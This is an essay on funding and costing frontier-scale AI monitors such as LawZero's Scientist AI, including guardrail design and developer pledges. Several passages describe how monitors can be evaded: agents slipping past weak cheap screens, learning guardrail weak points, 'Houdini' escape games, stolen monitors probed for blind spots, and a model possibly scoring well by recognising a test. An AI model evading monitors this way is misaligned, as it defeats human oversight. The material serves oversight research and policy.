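# Who should pay to train frontier-scale AI models built only for oversight

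## What an oversight-only model is and why its funding is disputed

An oversight-only model is an AI model that its makers train and run solely to monitor, assess or block the actions of other AI systems, and do not sell as a general product. It mostly oversees AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI systems, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch on a company's servers. A second model first estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain those estimates are. Ordinary software then compares the estimates with limits that people set beforehand, and blocks the patch if the estimated harm is over the limit.

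A system that sits between an agent and the world and rejects actions whose estimated risk is too high is called a guardrail. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, runs the best-known project to build one on a new kind of model. Its design, Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements are to be true, and LawZero does not train it to pursue goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the model puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that answer, the system estimates the chance that doing so leads to harm and the chance of the same harm if it releases nothing. Releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of harm, which is far too high for a poison, so the user gets a symbol for "no prediction" instead of a number. Comparing the two estimates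 is meant to keep the guardrail from blocking things because of dangers that exist anyway. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that society has to decide where the threshold should be, and that the answer depends on the kind of harm.

Scientist AI fits the definition of an oversight-only model in its first planned role. LawZero also expects it to help researchers generate hypotheses, and Bengio hopes to eventually build an agent on top of it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026, gives 2027 as the date for the first working products.

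A developer, or lab, is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Frontier scale means training resources comparable to those used for such models, so the threshold changes as new models appear. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model processes a vast body of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts that data well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as records of agents misbehaving, and costs far less. Inference is the use of the finished model. Every answer requires computing, so a monitor that checks each action of a busy agent adds costs for as long as the agent works. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can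 download and adapt, so a group without a developer's budget can build on a model that someone else has pretrained.

Some oversight will have to be automatic because people cannot reliably do all the checking themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 participants as they oversaw agents' coding work. The participants tested the code and looked over its results, but their checks never turned up the particular evidence needed to reveal a silent defect, and they were about as confident on tasks where they caught defects as on tasks where they did not. AI systems can also generate more output than humans can realistically review, a point made in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of an argument that Google DeepMind's models could not yet scheme against their overseers. It is much less settled how capable the automatic overseer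 must be, and most of the cost depends on that.

### How capable an overseer has to be

In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued that today's monitors are weak and that powerful agents will eventually get past them. A state-of-the-art agent used as the monitor would be strong enough, he said, but might itself deceive the people relying on it. He therefore wants a monitor with a frontier model's understanding but without its goals. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing needed, since someone would have to train two models, and Bengio agreed.

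However, he also said that a guardrail needs less computing than the agent it watches, because it specialises in predicting harm, while the later, agent-like version of Scientist AI would need a full frontier budget. So the most prominent advocate of these models does not think a monitor must match the scale of the system it watches. He wants a large training run partly because the mathematical guarantees he claims for Scientist AI hold only if it is trained from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model would lose those guarantees, though he thinks the result may well work anyway.

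The general worry about weak monitors has some experimental support. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set language models against each other in four games where a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to escape it. The Guard's chances fell as the Houdini's advantage in general ability grew, though the size of the drop varied a good deal between games. When the task was to hide a flaw in a program, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because more of its sabotaged programs worked at all, and less because it hid the flaws better. In debate, where the Guard judges an argument between two other models, extra ability helped the Guard but gave the debaters almost no advantage. The models tested are now old, and role-playing an escape is very different from a real attempt.

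How skill at a task changes with general ability probably matters more than any one result. In the model that Engels and colleagues fit, skill stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises, and levels off when there is nothing left to gain. The upper plateau matters to a funder because if checking for a certain harm reaches it at modest general ability, a frontier-scale monitor will check for that harm no better than a smaller one.

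Many checks seem to be of this kind, judging by much of what developers now run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's production filter against misuse. Its main component is an adapted version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A screen that uses much less compute checks all the traffic first and passes only a small part to that model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews similar cascades and reports that they keep most of the larger classifier's performance while using little more compute than the screen alone. But these filters look for people asking for dangerous help. An agent that conceals what it is doing is harder to detect, and success at catching misuse is only weak evidence about how well a filter would catch such an agent.

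Better instructions can also substitute for a better model. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models to spot when an assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address belonged. A twenty-line program caught every case, while the nine models averaged 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field closed 61% of the shortfall. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, but a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect, and the best models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the current frontier. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found something similar within one small model family, where versions of Qwen3 with and without explicit reasoning missed misbehaviour at markedly different rates.

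Another option is to adapt an existing open-weight model into a monitor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Such a monitor would be somewhat out of date, but that is a smaller handicap than being weak.

Smaller or adapted models should be enough when violations can be defined in advance and the monitored system makes mistakes but doesn't work around the monitor. Frontier scale is worth paying for if recognising the harm requires following a plan about as intricate as the agent can devise. It also matters if the agent has learned from past rejections where the guardrail is weak, a possibility Bengio takes seriously. Neither side has shown how common each situation will be.

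Both kinds of monitor miss some failures. To tell whether a model behaves differently when observed, a monitor must compare two runs. Xu proves that no monitor reading a single transcript, however capable, can do better than the information in that transcript allows.

The most likely arrangement uses cheap screens to check most actions and a strong model to check the doubtful ones. This would greatly reduce inference costs but not the cost of training the strong model, which somebody would still have to pay before the model could check anything.

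### Why developers may not pay, and what customers might

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from benefiting from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because everyone benefits from it while the company that provides it bears the cost.

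In a hypothetical example, a shared monitoring model costs $1 billion. It saves each of five developers $300 million in expected losses from lawsuits and from customers who would leave the whole industry after a disaster, and it saves everyone else $2.5 billion. The total benefit is $4 billion, four times the cost. No developer will buy the model alone, since it would spend $1 billion to save $300 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $200 million and comes out $100 million ahead. But a developer can free ride by contributing nothing while the other four pay $250 million each, and it still saves the full $300 million. If two developers do this, the remaining three would each owe $333 million for a benefit of $300 million, and the model would go unfunded.

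Developers leave the $2.5 billion out of their calculations because it is an externality, a cost that falls on people with no part in the decision. A government responsible for even half of those people would save them $1.25 billion and could sensibly pay for the whole model by itself. Blomquist and colleagues call such a payer a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do.

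Competition makes the developers' position harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build AI that matches people at most mental work. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three teach, each firm in the model spends a smaller share on safety as more rivals enter. Dropping out would not protect a firm, because a catastrophe would hit it anyway. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative. The model is theoretical and uses no data on what companies spend, but it fits Mengesha's (2026) argument, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that diffuse benefits and concentrated costs lead to systematic underinvestment in the capacity to respond when prevention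 fails.

The spending may still be worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than the few billion dollars an oversight-only model might cost. But his figure covers every kind of mitigation and depends on the spending being effective, which nobody has yet shown for an oversight-only model.

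Buyers do keep part of the benefit, though. The safety that a monitor brings to the world is a public good, but the monitor itself is what economists call a club good, because many customers can share it and the seller can exclude those who don't pay. A bank that wants to use agents but fears a ruinous mistake has its own reasons to pay for a guardrail, and Bengio expects banking and the military to be among the early markets. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, which gives other companies a similar reason. He also cites a forecast that the market for all AI trust, risk and security products, of which monitors would be one part, will reach US$21 billion a year by 2035. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told him that the staff would still celebrate if every other model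 became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's.

A business that depended on sales could not take that attitude. Customers pay for protection against their own losses, the equivalent of the $300 million in the example. A monitor funded by their fees will tend to get good at preventing those losses, which leaves harms to outsiders unaddressed by the market.

### Four tests for a payer

Bengio names companies, governments and philanthropists as possible funders of a full-scale model. Four tests help to compare them.

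Oversight needs enough funding to work. In September 2026, LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero 2026). Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions and a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. A funding shortfall can weaken regulation as well as the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to test new models. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staff and tools.

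The funding also has to last. A single large grant could pay for a training run and leave the second year unfunded, but inference costs recur daily, and a monitor strong enough for one generation of agents may not be strong enough for the next. AutoMonitor-Bench tested mainly models priced below $10 per million output tokens, on the grounds that monitors are expensive to run in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that cost alone can lead an organisation to forgo oversight it is able to carry out.

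Independence is harder to measure. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case observe that economic incentives favour weaker oversight, and that when AI systems help write the monitors that later watch them, an attacker can target the oversight too. Wiblin read Anthropic's published material on its Mythos model as saying that the company used Mythos to monitor itself, because no other model did the job as well. He thought a less intelligent judge of separate origin might therefore be worth having, and Bengio agreed. The need for money can also weaken independence. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* reports that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to be a check on Google, and set up a profit-making subsidiary when it could not raise the billions that training required.

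An oversight model also needs access to the systems it watches. A guardrail must receive an agent's proposed actions before they take effect, so it has to be integrated into the developer's or the customer's software. Anthropic's first screen works on the internal activity of the model it protects, which outsiders cannot see in a closed model. Only a system's operator can supply the second run that Xu's comparison requires. *Position* (2025), a policy paper, proposes a law requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to also release a small version, trained on the same data, for outsiders to study. That would help people design monitors but would not give those monitors access to live agents. An outside body must negotiate or rely on a law to get the access that a developer's own monitor has from the start.

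## What a frontier-scale oversight model would cost

Bengio's figures, hundreds of millions of dollars for a proof of concept and billions for a full-scale model, are round numbers. Developers have now disclosed enough about their own training for outsiders to estimate the total by adding up its parts. This estimate starts with the final training run, which produces the finished model but accounts for a fairly small share of the cost.

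### The final training run

Engineers measure training in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), responded to an OpenAI proposal about slowing AI progress and was not about prices, but the figure gives an upper limit on the computation most of these models needed. California and New York also use 10^26 operations as the threshold above which their AI laws treat a model as frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology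 outlet 机器之心.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the largest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure covers every stage of training. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. He assumes 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5 model and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the one that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. Nesov cut his earlier estimates after Kaplan's disclosure, which is a reason for caution about the new ones.

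To turn operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for an hour

Nvidia's H100, an older chip that is still widely available to rent, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. No run keeps every chip fully busy. At 40% of peak, or roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time. Dividing by 3,600 to convert seconds to hours gives about 70 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish in a little under four months.

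At $2 to $3 an hour, those 70 million hours cost $140 million to $210 million. Prices in mid-October 2026 were near the top of that range or above it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 on an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. At those prices, the run would cost $190 million or $245 million. The lower figure is more sensible, since anyone renting 70 million hours should be able to pay less than the advertised price. It may already be a little high, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the following weeks.

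Newer chips don't obviously lower the cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. Even if a Blackwell does three times the work of an H100, that is equivalent to renting an H100 for about $3.67 an hour.

The 40% is probably the least certain number here. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, but for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and only 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a quarter of the 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% of peak, that quarter would take about 70 million GPU-hours, more than the rest of the run, and the total cost would rise from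 $190 million to about $330 million. An oversight-only model might need less reinforcement learning, since it has to learn to judge actions but not to carry them out. A coarser number format would also save money. Denain and Wu estimate that the same chip runs about one and a half times as fast in that format, which would cut the cost by a third if the run kept the chips equally busy.

Owning the chips can be cheaper than renting them. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) priced past training runs both ways and found that rental prices gave figures about twice as high, on average, as hardware depreciation plus electricity. But an owner has to raise the money first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Training Google's Gemini Ultra took an estimated 35 megawatts,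 and a data centre of that size would cost about $1.3 billion at the same cost per megawatt. A government could recover that if it had years of other uses for the chips, but a charity with a single grant would do better to rent.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, because costs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Most of the 2026 Claude models seem to have cost far less than that trend predicts. The largest may still match it, because at $2.74 per chip-hour, the 1.5 × 10^27 operations that Nesov guesses for Anthropic's next model would cost $2.9 billion.

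### Experiments, staff and security

A developer also pays for experiments to test ideas, for generating artificial training data, and for models it never releases. Together with the final training run, these make up its research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released made up only 9.6% of that. They calculated shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

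Dividing the cost of the run by these shares gives a rough cost for the whole research programme. If the run costs $140 million to $210 million, the programme costs between $0.6 billion and $2.2 billion. At the October transaction price, the programme costs $0.84 billion using MiniMax's share, $1.5 billion using Z.ai's and $2 billion using OpenAI's.

The shares describe a company's work over a whole year, so they apply only loosely to a single model. OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for basic research and other products, while an oversight programme would have just one product. MiniMax may be less of an exception than it looks, because its high share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator that took about 40% of its spending on final runs. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound because they could remove the video models'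 final runs from the numerator but couldn't remove the video experiments from the denominator.

Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the things the public should be able to track.

A new entrant could not afford to repeat the leaders' experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, though that includes the cost of serving customers. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it even when each final training run is modest. So an oversight project can plausibly pay for a frontier-scale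 training run but not for a frontier research programme, and it will have to learn from other people's research.

Followers have some advantages over leaders. They can pick up ideas from publications and rumour, study how a leading model behaves, or train on text it wrote. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined, less than the October 2026 price of one run of 10^26 operations, and produced a range of commercial models with it. If followers save on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share fits this but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

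Two of these savings are worth less to an oversight project than to a commercial one. The first is training on another model's output. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A monitor trained this way might share Claude's blind spots, which would be a problem if its job was to monitor Claude. The second is copying methods, which only works if somebody has already used them at scale. For Scientist AI, LawZero could reuse much ordinary engineering, such as how to clean data and keep thousands of chips working together. But nobody has tried its training method at 10^26 operations, so LawZero would have to find out for itself whether the method still works at that scale.

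It can't get that answer entirely from small experiments either. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help small models little or not at all but help large ones a lot. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested it only at the smaller scale would probably drop it. Some experiments therefore have to be large, which makes them expensive.

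The next cost is staff. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute, so staff added 34% to the cost of compute. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year, so staff added 39%. The proportion was higher for the four models whose development costs Cottier and colleagues broke down, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total, adding 41% to 96% to the cost of hardware and energy.

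A staff allowance of 40% of research compute spending is reasonable for an organisation that pays well but cannot offer shares. If research compute costs $840 million, the allowance is about $340 million, enough to pay 225 people $500,000 a year each for three years.

Data and security are harder to price, and an allowance of 15% of research compute is little better than a guess. The computing budget already covers part of the data, because it includes generating artificial examples. The rest of the data spending would pay for text licences and for experts to label records of agents behaving badly. Security could easily cost more than it does for an ordinary product of the same size, because anyone who steals a copy of a monitor can privately test plans against it until they find one it doesn't flag.

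With both allowances, research compute of $840 million becomes a programme of about $1.3 billion.

### Cheaper routes

Training a smaller model from scratch with 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, would cost $19 million for the final run. Experiments at MiniMax's share, and the same allowances for staff, data and security, would bring the total to about $130 million. A model trained with 10^24 operations would certainly cost more than the $13 million this arithmetic gives, because the team would not shrink in proportion.

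The rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how much capability this gives up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in computing puts a model about 15 months behind. The gap is probably wider for very small models if recent improvements are the kind Davidson describes, which mostly help large models.

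Smaller models may also be less trustworthy. Anthropic ran an automated audit of four models that went through the same later stages of training and scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Scores fell steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it recognised the test. The audit covered general assistants, and a model that only predicts harm might not follow the same pattern.

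Fine-tuning a strong open-weight model is cheaper still. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on 10 billion tokens of agent records would therefore take 3 × 10^21 operations, or about 2,100 GPU-hours, and cost less than $6,000. A hundred attempts would cost under $600,000. A serious programme of reinforcement learning, with 10^24 operations at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, would cost under $8 million. Nearly all the money would go on people and data. Fifty staff at $500,000 each cost $25 million a year, so $30 million to $50 million would cover a good first version.

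Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones when the International AI Safety Report compared them in late 2025. If that still holds, the adapted model would be more capable than the small model trained from scratch, at perhaps a third of the price. The small model would then make sense mainly for a payer who wants the mathematical guarantees that Bengio says only training from scratch can give, or who has to know everything that went into the model.

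The people adapting an open-weight model usually can't inspect what its maker trained it on, and it may be more closely related to the monitored system than they would like. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. They put little weight on this, since the web is now full of text that Claude wrote and the model could have picked up the habit there. Still, a payer who adapts an open-weight model to get a judge of separate origin might not get one. The payer would also depend on companies continuing to release their models' weights, which they can stop doing at any time.

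### Keeping up with the frontier

A monitor falls behind as the agents it watches improve. Anthropic tracks its models on an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, a gain of about 10 points in eight months. In 2026 the score rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 186.3 in November for the best model Anthropic uses internally, a gain of more than 16 points in five months. A monitor that matched the frontier in June would have been well behind it by November.

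A monitor meant to watch agents working inside a developer also has to keep pace with models that outsiders can't yet test. The November model was still unreleased in early December. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. By August 2026 Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

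It is hard to tell whether this pace will last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Measures of what the models can do have not sped up nearly as much, as Radar Digital notes, and researchers disagree about why. A monitor's capabilities matter more than its pretraining loss.

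Retraining a model doesn't always require starting from scratch. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, so most of the 10-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 must have come from later stages of training. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now often continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting a new one. A monitor's owner could do the same and replace the expensive base model only occasionally.

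However, a model like Scientist AI may not be able to make this saving. The later stage that improved the Sonnet models so much was largely reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan warns that when the rewards contain mistakes, this kind of training can amplify misaligned behaviour and teach a model to pursue high scores. LawZero wants a model without goals, so it has good reason to be wary of reinforcement learning. But avoiding it can leave a model less capable. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149. A monitor that relied on prediction alone might need far more pretraining to understand as much as the agents it watches.

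The cost of retraining depends on how closely the monitor has to keep up with the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one run. If so, the training run for each new generation would cost another $190 million at constant prices. A team that has done it once should need fewer experiments the second time. If the experiments cost as much as the run, a yearly update would cost about $590 million, including staff, data and security.

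The cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls quickly. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the run that cost $190 million in 2026 would cost $32 million in 2027 and about $5 million in 2028. A payer willing to stay a year behind could therefore spend about a sixth of the frontier budget. Outsiders may not get the full sixfold saving, though, because developers keep some improvements secret, and outsiders can use those only after they leak or someone else rediscovers them.

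### Running the monitor

The cost of running a monitor depends on how many tokens it processes per token the agent processes. Nobody seems to have published this ratio for a strong monitor, but an example gives a rough idea.

Suppose that at each step an agent reads 4,000 tokens of files and program output, then writes 1,000 tokens, including the action it proposes. A monitor as large as the agent reads all 5,000 and writes a 200-token estimate of the risk. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the agent's step costs as much as writing 1,800 tokens, and the monitor's check costs as much as writing 1,200. The monitor processes slightly more tokens than the agent but writes fewer of them, so each check adds two thirds to the cost of the step. If the monitor also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its estimate, the check costs more than the step.

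Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, about 40% of its combined spending on research and inference computing, according to Epoch AI. If that share was unchanged in late 2026, when combined spending was running at close to $40 billion a year, inference was costing about $16 billion a year. Checking all of it with a monitor as large as the model being checked would cost about $10.7 billion a year, roughly eight times the $1.3 billion needed to build the monitor. This is roughly an upper limit, because much of the traffic is ordinary conversation with no agent involved.

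Cheap screens like those developers already run make the cost manageable. The yearly cost drops to about $530 million if the screen passes 5% of the traffic to the strong monitor, and to about $50 million if it passes 0.5%. However, the strong monitor never checks harmful actions that the screen fails to flag, so an agent could avoid it just by looking harmless to a much less intelligent screen.

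The price of running a model of fixed ability has also been falling fast. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier gives a range of nine-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but isn't sure the trend will continue. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending on computing rises about fourfold a year, and if the price of the newest models stays roughly constant, the number of steps to check rises at a similar rate. Even at the slow end of Cottier's range, an unchanged monitor could check four times as many steps a year later for less than half the money. But by then the monitor would be a year out of date and checking newer agents.

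Training is a lump sum that stays the same whether the monitor checks one agent or a million. Running costs rise with every action the monitor checks, so they are easy to charge to the developer or customer whose agent is being checked. A funder from outside the industry could therefore pay to train the model and leave its users to pay for the checks.

### Low, middle and high cases

The low case assumes a developer that follows others and copies their methods well enough to use only half its research compute on experiments, a smaller share than at any of Denain and Wu's three companies. It also assumes cheaper chips, and that models after the first are a year behind the frontier. The middle case uses the October price and MiniMax's share for experiments, with a new frontier model trained each year. In the high case, the model is as large as Nesov's guess for Fable 5, experiments take the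 same share of the budget as at OpenAI, and the whole programme is repeated every year. All three cases add 55% to the cost of research compute to cover staff, data and security. The running costs are for one developer with Anthropic's traffic in late 2026 and exclude the cheap screens.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the final training run | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
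| Price per GPU-hour | $2.00 | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| Cost of the final training run | $140 million | $190 million | $570 million |
| Final run as a share of research compute | 50% | 22.6% | 9.6% |
| Research compute | $280 million | $840 million | $5.9 billion |
| Staff, data and security | $150 million | $460 million | $3.3 billion |
| **Total to build** | **$430 million** | **$1.3 billion** | **$9.2 billion** |
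| Retraining, per year | $70 million | $590 million | $9.2 billion |
| Share of traffic the strong monitor checks | 0.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Running, per year | $50 million | $530 million | $10.7 billion |
| **Building, four retrainings and five years of running** | **$1.0 billion** | **$6.3 billion** | **$99 billion** |

The high case combines every expensive assumption, and nobody is proposing to spend that much. Bengio's figure of "billions" for a full-scale model falls between the middle and high totals for building one.

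The cost of building the monitor depends most on the share of research compute used for experiments. Between the low and high cases, that share changes the total about fivefold, while the size of the training run changes it threefold and the price of chips changes it by less than half. Once the monitor is in use, the share of traffic it checks matters far more. Over five years, swapping MiniMax's experiment share for OpenAI's adds $1.8 billion to the middle case, while checking all the traffic instead of 5% adds about $51 billion.

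## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that pay for their own oversight

At present, the company that trains an AI agent usually also trains, pays for and runs the monitor that watches it. The large developers can easily afford to build an oversight-only model. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure by late 2026, so the $1.3 billion that the middle case allows for building the model is about 12 days' spending. Running it on 5% of traffic would add a little over 1% to the yearly bill. A developer would probably pay less than $1.3 billion, because half of that sum is for experiments, many of which it has already done for its own products.

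It is less clear that a company will keep paying when its products need the same chips. OpenAI once made a public promise of this kind.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. According to Fortune (2024), the company said it would give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

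Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the computing power. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Fortune's sources are unnamed, but both investigations reported a large shortfall.

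One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never settled whether its promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they tie the promise to the computing OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing then grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 1.3% of the total after one year and less than 0.1% after three. Even 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 0.3% after three years. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still have been giving the team a tiny share of its computing by 2026.

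OpenAI didn't define which work counted, either. In 2024 it said it was still upholding the commitment, which by then it described as covering safety work across the whole company. A company can meet a target like that partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway, such as building filters for its products.

By Denain and Wu's estimate, 20 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost roughly $1 billion, slightly more than the research compute for an oversight-only model would cost in the middle case. One or two percent cost roughly $50 million to $100 million, enough to adapt an open-weight model into a monitor but not to pay for a single training run of 10^26 operations.

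The Superalignment team was meant to do research, not to run a monitor, and OpenAI has since built a system that monitors its internal agents. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI funds monitoring today, but better evidence about how to write a pledge. Outsiders could hold a company to a number of GPU-hours per quarter, or to a share of each year's computing, if the company also listed the work that counts and let someone else see the figures.

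### What outsiders know about the monitors

Anthropic has accepted in principle that the public should be able to follow how it allocates its computing. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an outside non-profit that tests frontier models, was working inside the company and planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

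A single figure for safety spending would still leave out most of what a funder needs to know. It would combine research on making models behave well with the cost of training and running monitors. A funder deciding whether to pay for an outside monitor would want to know the developer's budget for its own monitor and, above all, what share of agents' actions a strong model checks.

More is public about how well the monitors work, mostly because METR has tried to get past them. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that these were in the system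 as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

The two exercises took nine person-weeks, which would cost less than $100,000 at the $500,000 a year per person assumed in the cost estimate. Testing a developer's monitor therefore costs far less than building one, and the testers' main difficulty is getting permission.

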